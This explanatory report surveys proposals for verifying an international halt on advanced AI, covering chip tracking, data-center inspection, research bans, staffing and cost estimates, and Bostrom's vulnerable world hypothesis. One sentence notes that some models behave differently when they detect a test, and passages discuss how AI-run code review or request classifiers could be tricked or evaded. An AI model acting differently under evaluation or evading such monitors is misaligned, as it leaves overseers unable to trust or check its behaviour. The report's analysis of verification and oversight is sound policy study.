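Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments both track AI chips and look for large data centers, which are conspicuous, but rely mainly on tracking the chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and in 2024 more than 80% of their electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who started with buildings would visit many that held no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. In each building, they would still have to look for the chips and check what they were being used for.

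Scher and Thiergart also doubt that searching for buildings would work reliably. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 AI chips if it had the chips, so the main safeguard is to know where the chips went. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and inspectors can watch them far more easily than every building with a large electricity supply. The argument matters less for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide a site and have more employees who might report it.

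### Following new chips from the factory

Monitoring would begin at the factories that make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory, a specialised component made mostly by two or three companies. Inspectors would follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly, and then the finished chips until they were installed at a registered site. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

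Members of the agreement could normally sell chips to one another, but would need approval from both the United States and China to transfer chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because AI chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for much longer. The governing council could also cap the total number of chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement. If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips, though inspectors would still have to check that factories had not restarted production.

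A long ban should be easier to maintain because chips eventually fail. If every new chip is recorded when it leaves the factory, the stock of unlocated chips shrinks as old ones fail, and searching for old chips gradually matters less than monitoring production. The stock may shrink slowly, however. Owners replace working chips partly to get better ones, and the draft would also forbid research into better chips, so an old H100 could stay valuable until it broke.

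The number of factories may not stay so small. China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, and a ban lasting decades would give other countries time to learn how to make them. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring could probably prevent covert production for years, but they worry that highly capable AI, if available, could help people find new ways to make chips. A pivotal act presupposes that such an AI exists, so the enforcers would have to keep it and any comparable AI away from would-be chip makers.

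### Moving chips into monitored sites

Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, if they met the security requirements. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into a limited number of shared sites, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Every site might, for example, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights so that inspectors could reach it.

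Scher and colleagues think concentrating the chips is the only feasible option today, short of destroying them, because current chips lack the security features that would let inspectors trust remote reports. Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement. Better hardware might one day let governments leave the chips where they are. A 2024 report on secure chips estimated that ideal versions of this hardware were two to five years away. Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report and concluded that it would still take two to five years.

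### Checking what the chips are doing

Switched-off chips are the easiest to check, and under the draft, owners would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. But Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing AI, so inspectors also need to tell whether running chips are being used for inference or training.

Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips one of the most promising methods if governments need to act soon. During large-scale training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Chips running a finished model need to send out much less data, particularly if the output is text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to everything outside it. The group could then run a model but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could enforce these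 limits with network equipment, cameras and visits, without reading anyone's code. However, the slow connections would hamper permitted work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication might make the limits less effective.

Inspectors can also rerun part of the work. The operator of a data center keeps a log of what the chips did, and inspectors repeat selected parts on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the chip hours spent on that work count as verified. Inspectors then check whether the unverified hours would be enough for a banned run.

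Inspectors would have to account for a large site's activity very precisely. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second. A site with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a banned run would use less than 4% of a month's capacity, or about 0.3% of a year's. Inspectors who could account for 95% of the site's activity still could not rule out a violation from the log alone, so they would probably need limits on the connections as well.

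Rerunning also requires access to code and perhaps to model weights, which a government may guard as closely as its military secrets. Both sides would have to trust the computers that do the checking. Scher and Thiergart think this could take years of joint work, because either side might suspect that a company in the supply chain had planted a weakness in the hardware.

Inspectors could also learn a facility's normal pattern of power use while they have temporary access to its code, and then watch for departures from it. Scher and Thiergart consider most such measurements easy to fake without that access.

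These methods mostly show whether somebody is training a new model, but after a pivotal act inspectors might also have to monitor inference. Many AI companies already monitor their customers' requests for signs of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this monitoring is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of a dangerous model in a few closely watched data centers. Preparing to protect them against the most capable states could take many years, so the group behind a pivotal act would need to start early.

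### Six layers of verification

No single check is reliable enough to carry a ban by itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the available methods into six largely independent layers, drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts. Their paper is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, which had not yet put it through formal peer review, and it concerns negotiated agreements. The layers are:

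- security features built into the chips, which could record what each chip does;
- devices on the cables between chips, which could intercept traffic and check it against the declared work;
- external sensors, such as power meters, combined with partial reruns;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if governments fully built it, so the layers could back one another up. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation. If the six layers were independent, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 1.6%. However, Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress. If only the other three worked, the chance of a miss would be 12.5%.

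The chance of a miss may be higher than 12.5%, because these layers are not fully independent. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Intelligence agencies have other sources, such as intercepted communications, but they also rely partly on informers. A small, loyal team could defeat all three layers at once, and the chance of a miss would then be closer to the 50% for one layer.

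The scheme by Baker and colleagues also has a much narrower scope than MIRI's. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is at least a hundred times lower. The six layers would therefore help monitor the large sites in MIRI's plan, but Baker and colleagues do not claim that the layers would find the small clusters.

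The next table shows estimates of which tools governments could use immediately and which still need research. The ones from Scher and Thiergart date from 2024 and give the time needed to get a tool ready, assuming someone does the work.

| Tool | Readiness | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, on-site counts | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews | Little preparation needed | Baker and colleagues |
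| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeters | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Limits on connections between chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
| Seals and packaging that reveal tampering | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks by timed signals | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
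| Secure monitoring built into new chips | 2–5 years, then time to replace old chips | Scher and colleagues |

To check a chip's location, several servers at known places would each send it a signal and time its answer. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would show which region a chip is in, but not which building. The check also depends on keeping secret the digital key that the chip uses to prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would protect it from a determined state.

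The secure processor is a small additional computer that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It could record the chip's activity or restrict which other chips it communicates with, and the enclosure could destroy the chip if opened. Because the processor can be much simpler than the AI chip, developers could design it faster and check it more thoroughly. But technicians would need physical access to every existing chip to install the processors, so inspectors would have to find the chips first.

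In the near term, a monitoring regime would consist mainly of inspectors with access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Governments could start quickly, but they would have to accept foreign inspectors at some of their most sensitive sites for years.

### Responding to violations

If one government accused another of a violation, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council that runs the agreement could then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The United States and China, the council's first members,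 would both have to agree to each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

The challenge inspection procedure would take about six days, even without delays on the council. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a banned run in little more than one day, and a cluster of 1,000 could do so in twelve days. Challenge inspections therefore suit clusters small enough to need months. To stop a violation at a large site, the regime would have to know about the site before the run began, or act without waiting for the procedure. The draft allows governments to act faster in an emergency.

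Scher and colleagues would begin with more monitoring, the surrender of hardware, trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, but would have to stop once the project was no longer a threat. The possibility of force backs up the earlier steps, since inspectors cannot make a determined state let them in. After a pivotal act, the enforcing group could skip the complaints procedure and respond within hours, but no one outside the group would have checked its evidence first.

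### Cost and staffing

The published designs contain little information about cost. Scher and colleagues would fund the inspectorate through contributions from the council's members, but they don't estimate the total cost or the number of staff. Scher and Thiergart give no figures and mainly discuss two drawbacks, the loss of privacy if inspectors had to monitor consumer hardware and the security risks of inspecting military data centers. They think the danger from AI would usually outweigh these drawbacks.

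Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers with a capacity above 10 megawatts. The United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and doing the same at 500 data centers would require about 1,000 inspectors. Round-the-clock coverage would need many more, because filling one post at all hours takes about five people. Keeping two American and two Chinese inspectors on duty at every site would therefore require about 20 people per site, or 10,000 in total.

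Neither total is a forecast. Many of the 500 sites may hold no AI chips, while new data centers and the shared sites for small clusters would add to the number. The totals also exclude the people who would monitor factories, check sales records, investigate the black market and analyze intelligence. Cameras and sensors could reduce the need for guards at known sites, but would help less in finding unknown ones.

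Buying chips from their owners would cost more than the inspectors' salaries, at least at first. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 100,000 chips would cost $3.1 billion and 1 million would cost $31 billion. Used chips should be cheaper, and many owners might prefer to keep theirs at a monitored site. The largest expense could be owners' lost income from idle chips, because any chip whose use inspectors cannot verify has to stay off until the verification tools are ready.

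## How would software and researchers be inspected?

Barnett's findings suggest that limiting chips alone would not stop people from finding ways to build AGI with less computing power. To keep up, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary to prevent the premature development of ASI. *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper of June 2026, lists continued algorithmic progress, the spread of hardware and the release of dangerous models among the developments that could make it effectively impossible for governments to restrain AI.

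### What the draft would forbid

MIRI's draft for a negotiated halt covers research that would materially advance AI towards ASI or undermine verification. It names four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or greatly cut the computing it needs;
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of evading the FLOP thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
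- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The list includes chip research because data centers with more efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide, and because new manufacturing methods might not need the few factories that inspectors can watch.

A division of the inspectorate would sort all this research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments would have to stop prohibited research everywhere in their territory. The draft calls both classes "restricted research", while Scher's 2026 paper on verification uses the term only for the prohibited class. The draft also forbids helping with prohibited research, which includes funding, teaching, publishing, hosting and supplying chips. Without that rule, a company in one country could hire someone in a second country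 to operate chips in a third, and each government could claim that nothing illegal had happened in its territory.

Medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications would stay unrestricted, as long as the work did not advance general abilities. It is hard to tell in advance which work will do so. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, which a reviewer in 2017 might well have classed as an application. The draft lets the division move the boundaries as circumstances change, and asks each government to set up a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries that people make by accident.

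### Three kinds of violator

Scher uses this draft as his framework and asks how governments could check that others were obeying the research ban. He leaves open exactly which research it should cover. He considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with excellent security and hidden data centers. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, though such companies generally obey the law. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might carry on out of conviction. If they made progress at all, it would probably be slow or come from an entirely new approach.

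The known companies can be required to accept monitoring. For the other two, the main problem is discovering that a project exists. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms follows this division. Eight are for finding hidden projects, twelve are for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense but would give governments more confidence. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by his own informal judgement of costs and benefits.

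### Finding hidden projects

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find hidden projects. They can reveal a project that satellites and sales records miss, and can explain what it is for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects through their information, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. That model would suit companies better than governments, because a secret state project pays no fine that could fund a reward. The MIRI draft leaves rewards optional, since governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. It relies on asylum for whistleblowers and their families, a ban on retaliation, and a rule that makes non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against them.

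A government running a secret project could also block or alter an informer's messages. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet every employee for the same length of time, so that a long meeting does not reveal who the informer is. They also worry that staff may not know enough to recognise a violation. Inspectors could therefore ask employees to check the government's declarations against what they have seen at work.

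Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting the project in any year, independently of the others. With 200 members, about the number of authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, the chance that nobody reports it within a year is about 13%. With 20 members, it is 82%. Members of a state project would probably be less likely to report it, because the state would choose people it trusted and could threaten their families. Whistleblowing places little burden on researchers who obey the rules, but the person who reports may have to leave home for good.

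Inspectors would interview researchers with relevant experience, including those who would not come forward on their own, and ask whether they had done forbidden work since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise to prevent misconduct. Supervision protects the researcher from the foreign officials, but someone working on a secret state project would be unlikely to admit it in front of their own government.

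Scher suggests research into lie detection as an additional check. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could be a useful reason to investigate further. But if few of the people tested are lying, most of those investigated would be innocent. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 researchers, ten of whom are violators, using a test that catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. The test would flag eight violators and 999 innocent researchers.

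A search warrant would give inspectors access to a suspect's property, files and computers. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search can turn up a record of forbidden work even after the chips are gone. Scher proposes international warrants, to keep governments from going easy on their own citizens or abusing their power over other countries' citizens. A judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve each one. He cites the short-notice inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a country has no right to refuse, although no country has ever requested one. MIRI's draft is weaker on this point, since both the United States and China would have to approve a challenge inspection. A search is the most intrusive method of finding hidden projects for the person searched, and inspectors would need some evidence before starting one.

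Much of that evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which could follow communications, hiring, chip rentals and the movements of known experts. They would have less to go on than when searching for secret weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centers leave a conspicuous physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. Rogue academics may be easier to find than states, because people who break the ban out of conviction might publish their results or organise events. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers for unregistered chips. These could hinder a hidden project by making real recruiters hard to trust, though they would also give honest researchers reason to suspect unusual job offers.

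After a pivotal act, interviews and warrants would be of little use where local authorities refused to help, and people who resented the ban would have less reason to inform on their neighbours.

### Watching known laboratories

Scher's first choice for companies that have declared themselves is automated code review. An AI system would read all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, and report only signs of forbidden research, such as a new training algorithm. Software companies already use automated tools to look for bugs and security flaws. Inspectors would have to confirm that the review ran every time it should, and that nobody could trick the system or train it to miss violations. Because no human reads the code unless the system raises an alarm, this intrudes less on employees' privacy than most of the alternatives, but the company would still have to trust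 a foreign-approved program with its most valuable secrets.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected organisations, like the inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They could question people, attend meetings and notice when a team's account of its work did not match what it was doing. A cheaper option would be to require organisations to keep records and hand over those that inspectors request. These records would be weaker evidence because the organisation writes them itself.

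Both methods miss work that employees do elsewhere, so Scher considers putting monitoring software, overseen by inspectors, on the work devices of high-risk researchers. Many employers and classified government programmes already use such software, but external inspectors would be new. A determined researcher could switch to a personal laptop, so the next step is a controlled workplace with secure rooms where phones are banned. Inspectors would also have access to badge records and network logs, which some companies already use to catch staff secretly working a second job.

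Controlled workplaces would change researchers' lives more than any other measure on the list except a search. People who work with state secrets accept similar conditions when they take the job. Under a research ban, the conditions would also apply to people who had chosen commercial or academic work, and they might be able to avoid them only by leaving the field. Scher reserves this measure for cases where states fear that ordinary monitoring will not be enough.

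Researchers doing controlled work might also have to submit their plans before starting and their results before publishing. The main purpose of reviewing plans is to prevent accidents. Review also removes an excuse, because anyone who did forbidden work would have either been approved by mistake or avoided review. Reviews of medical experiments are slow, but Scher thinks automation could speed up the process. Reviewing results would keep a forbidden method from spreading once someone has found it. Two American laws provide precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons design information secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government stop inventors from publishing patent applications. Computer scientists often develop their work in public, but those in high-risk areas would have to stop.

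All of these measures work only if inspectors know about the organisation and it is reasonably cooperative. A company that moved its forbidden work to an unregistered subsidiary would pass every audit at its main office. Inspectors could test the company's finished models for unexplained improvements, but some models now behave differently when they detect a test, and inspectors would never get to test a secret model.

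### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

The number of people affected depends on who counts as a relevant researcher. Scher and colleagues give the figures below. The last column assumes, for illustration, that one interview takes a team a full day, including preparation, and that each team works 200 days a year.

| Definition | Number of people | Teams for one interview each per year |
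|---|---|---|
| Core group behind leading models | Hundreds | Up to 5 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 25 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 350 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 5,000 |
| Anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions | 50,000 for every 10 million |

The figure of 5,000 is based on the contributor lists of six leading models, which total 2,708 names, plus an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. For the core group, Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who headed an AGI laboratory at Amazon and guessed in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a giant computing budget. The hardware companies have almost 900,000 employees, but only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. The top of the range is based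 on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In their 2026 paper, Scher and colleagues consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

A list of tens of thousands of experts is manageable, and it is the right size if the danger comes from people who could push today's methods further, which takes rare skills and access to large experiments. But a new approach might come from neuroscience or mathematics, from someone who has never worked for an AI company and is not on the list. A state could also train new researchers in secret, given enough time. The list would therefore be most useful in the first years of a ban, when nearly everyone capable of the work already has a public record of it.

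The draft would also track where former AI researchers work. Many would lose their jobs when the ban began, which would make them easier for a hidden project to recruit. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work, and suggest that governments could pay AI researchers for similar reasons.

### When AI systems do the research

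The head counts assume that people do the research, which is already only partly true. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are the company's own, and the second relies on ratings by its own models. Agents did less well in an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which gave them questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

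Scher expects this shift to be well advanced by the time any agreement takes effect. As long as people are necessary, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either, but once AI systems can do the work, it needs only chips. On the assumptions used above, a project with five human members would have a 95% chance of going unreported for a year. Inspectors would learn little about it from interviews and employment records, and a list of tens of thousands of experts would no longer cover most of the world's research capacity.

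How much automated researchers would help a violator depends on how much the need for large experiments slows research. Engineers report that many ideas succeed in small tests and then fail in large ones. If this is the main obstacle, a thousand automated researchers with few chips would spend most of their time waiting for results, and a violator would need a cluster large enough for inspectors to notice. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how severe this bottleneck is, and nobody outside the leading companies has the evidence to settle the question.

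Inspectors would also have to watch models in use. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing systems could contribute much to developing superintelligence. The 2026 figures make that harder to rely on. If a permitted model can do research, inspectors need to know whether someone is using it to design a better one. Classifiers could scan requests and answers for forbidden research. But users could disguise their requests, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

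Chips could instead be designed to run only models that inspectors had approved. The closest precedent is the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Inspectors would also need to decide which models to approve, but nobody can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Scher also suggests keeping new models from learning the skills needed for AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data and setting a maximum score on tests of those skills. A model trained on so little code would be much less useful for ordinary programming.

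These controls work only while someone can restrict access to the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. If an open model were good enough to automate AI research, anyone with unmonitored chips could use it, and a later ban could not undo the release. Scher's remaining proposals therefore concern secrecy, such as better security at AI companies and international norms against releasing dangerous weights. He doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. Algorithms are even harder to protect than weights, because the important part of a new one may be small enough to remember.

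Automation would make inspection easier in one way, because monitoring a machine's work raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person's. Inspectors could demand complete logs from an AI system, which they could never do with a person's thoughts. This advantage is smaller for systems that serve the public, because their logs would contain people's private conversations.

Scher concludes that secret data centers are the hardest problem. A hidden site can run both the experiments and the AI researchers that design them, and none of the methods for inspecting declared organisations would detect it. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies offer the best chance of finding such sites, and automated review is best for the known ones. He also puts high value on checking every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which would stop a small hidden project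 from using those large clusters to exploit its discoveries. He remains uncertain how easy verification would be overall.

Some advocates of a different agreement are more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about a proposal called Plan A, report that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But Plan A allows AI development to continue, so a hidden project has to keep up with legal ones. Under a ban, legal projects would not advance, and a hidden one would only have to reach the dangerous level eventually. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the remaining 1% would be 100,000 chips, which together could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Those chips are presumably scattered among many owners, which makes the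 comparison less alarming, but there are still too many to ignore.

### The objection from scientific freedom

A research ban would punish people for ideas and experiments that have harmed nobody, and would let officials decide which questions scientists may ask. In the United States it would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered what would happen if the government classified AI research as it classifies nuclear secrets. They expect the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to cover academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Classification would then be a "classic prior restraint", a government action that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

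A court might accept everything MIRI says about the risk of superintelligence and still doubt that publishing a particular paper would cause immediate harm. That could be very difficult to prove, because most papers contribute a small gain in efficiency and the danger comes from many of them together.

The legal precedents are inconclusive. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export encryption software, because they kept him from teaching or publishing his own algorithm. A district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. The appeals court was more cautious about code that only a machine can read, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. The rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created has not been fully tested in court either. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*,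 from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

According to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment does not cover hardware and probably does not protect model weights. A government could therefore limit chips and the release of models more easily than it could ban publication. But the measures that courts would accept most readily become less effective as algorithms improve.

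Scher and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that the ban can be narrow. They expect it to do negligible damage outside AI, though they concede that it may have to be broad within the field. They also cite cases in which scientists restricted their own work. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Mark and Scher cite an earlier example, the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 was among the first to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished finding was that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

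The graphite case shows that keeping one result secret can slow a rival, but both examples were temporary and voluntary, and neither needed an international police force. A ban on AI research would have to bind people who think the danger is imaginary. It would also have to allow alignment research, since the negotiated halt is supposed to end when that research succeeds. Alignment researchers study and modify the same models as other AI researchers, often with the same techniques, so inspectors would find their work the hardest to classify.

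An alternative is to make AI research public. The July 2026 Planned Obsolescence post *total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, defends this part of Plan A. Anyone could see any AI researcher's code, designs and results, and run the same experiments, while the model weights stayed secure. Governments would discuss the work that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. Outsiders, including experts at rival companies, could spot violations, so the rules would not need to define every borderline case beforehand. The writer, who had spent months negotiating with AI companies over what an evaluation could disclose, acknowledges that the companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

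Openness disrupts science less than secrecy does, and it makes known laboratories far easier to check. It would also give every new method to the hidden projects that worry Scher most. That may be tolerable in an agreement that keeps the open projects ahead, but under a lasting ban each published improvement would reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

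## When would inspection have to become surveillance of everyone?

The inspections described so far would cover data centers, chip factories and tens of thousands of specialists. If people could train a dangerous AI on an ordinary computer, anyone who owned one could break the ban, and inspectors could no longer work from a list of sites and experts. The best-known analysis of what governments would then have to do is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which covers dangerous technologies in general and mentions AI only in passing.

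### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example, which he calls "easy nukes", is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, physicists could not keep the secret for long, because others would rediscover it. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would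 hide some, and pieces of glass would lie around for years. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, even if governments resorted to constant surveillance and summary executions.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features:

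- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

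He distinguishes four types of vulnerability by what causes the disaster:

- In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith cause a disaster by accident. In his example, a physics experiment unexpectedly starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.
- In Type 1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about, as in "easy nukes".
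- In Type 2a, a few powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so. An example is a world in which whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation.
- In Type 2b, a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one.

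### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing the motives that lead to disaster, greatly improving policing, and greatly improving global governance. He thinks the first two have only limited promise.

Bostrom argues that stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He accepts narrower restrictions, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could make it easier to build a bomb in secret. A ban on AGI is also a narrow restriction, so his objection to stopping all invention does not count against it. But he warns that slowing down dangerous technologies is not enough by itself if a vulnerability lasts for a long time, and this applies to a permanent ban.

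Changing people's motives would do little against a Type 1 vulnerability. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization with some future weapon, so Bostrom treats the number as about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction moves it only 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the uncertainty covers three to six such steps, that reduces the risk by only 5–10%, the range Bostrom gives. For Type 2b, he guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income could tempt half the world's population into a harmful act. Changing motives looks more useful for Type 2a, where a more peaceful attitude in a few governments could make a large difference.

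Restricting materials works well when the ingredients are rare but fails when they are already widely available. Censorship slows the spread of an idea but does not prevent its rediscovery, and the threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die. The remaining options are preventive policing and, where states themselves are the problem, stronger global governance. Bostrom defines preventive policing as a state's capacity to stop any person or small group, with extremely high reliability, from committing a highly illegal act.

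### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activity in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch an inspector, the police or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose, as a reminder that governments could use such a system in other ways.

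He suggests that monitoring the entire world may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he writes, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. That requires world GDP per head above $14,000. When the paper appeared, GDP per head was about $11,000 at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2% of GDP. Adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP per head was about $18,000 and the share about 0.8%. By 2025, GDP per head at market rates had risen to about $14,000, which puts the cost at about 1%.

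Market exchange rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras, chips and network equipment, which sell at world prices. Purchasing power is more relevant to the officers' wages. The total would be more than $1 trillion a year on either measure, so the claim is roughly right, but it depends on a price that Bostrom assumes and does not estimate. The burden would also be heavier in poor countries than the world average suggests. Where GDP is $700 a head, $140 is a fifth of it, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system.

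Wages might be a small part of the cost. If each of 8 billion people triggered one alarm a month, and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the work would take 8 billion hours a year, or 4 million officers working 2,000 hours each. At $10 an hour, their wages would come to $10 a year for each person monitored. Bostrom adds that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, if it worked as intended.

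False accusations could be a bigger problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly accused just one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would accuse 800,000, or a hundred for every genuine plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support jailing people at that ratio after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities. They might not support it before any disaster.

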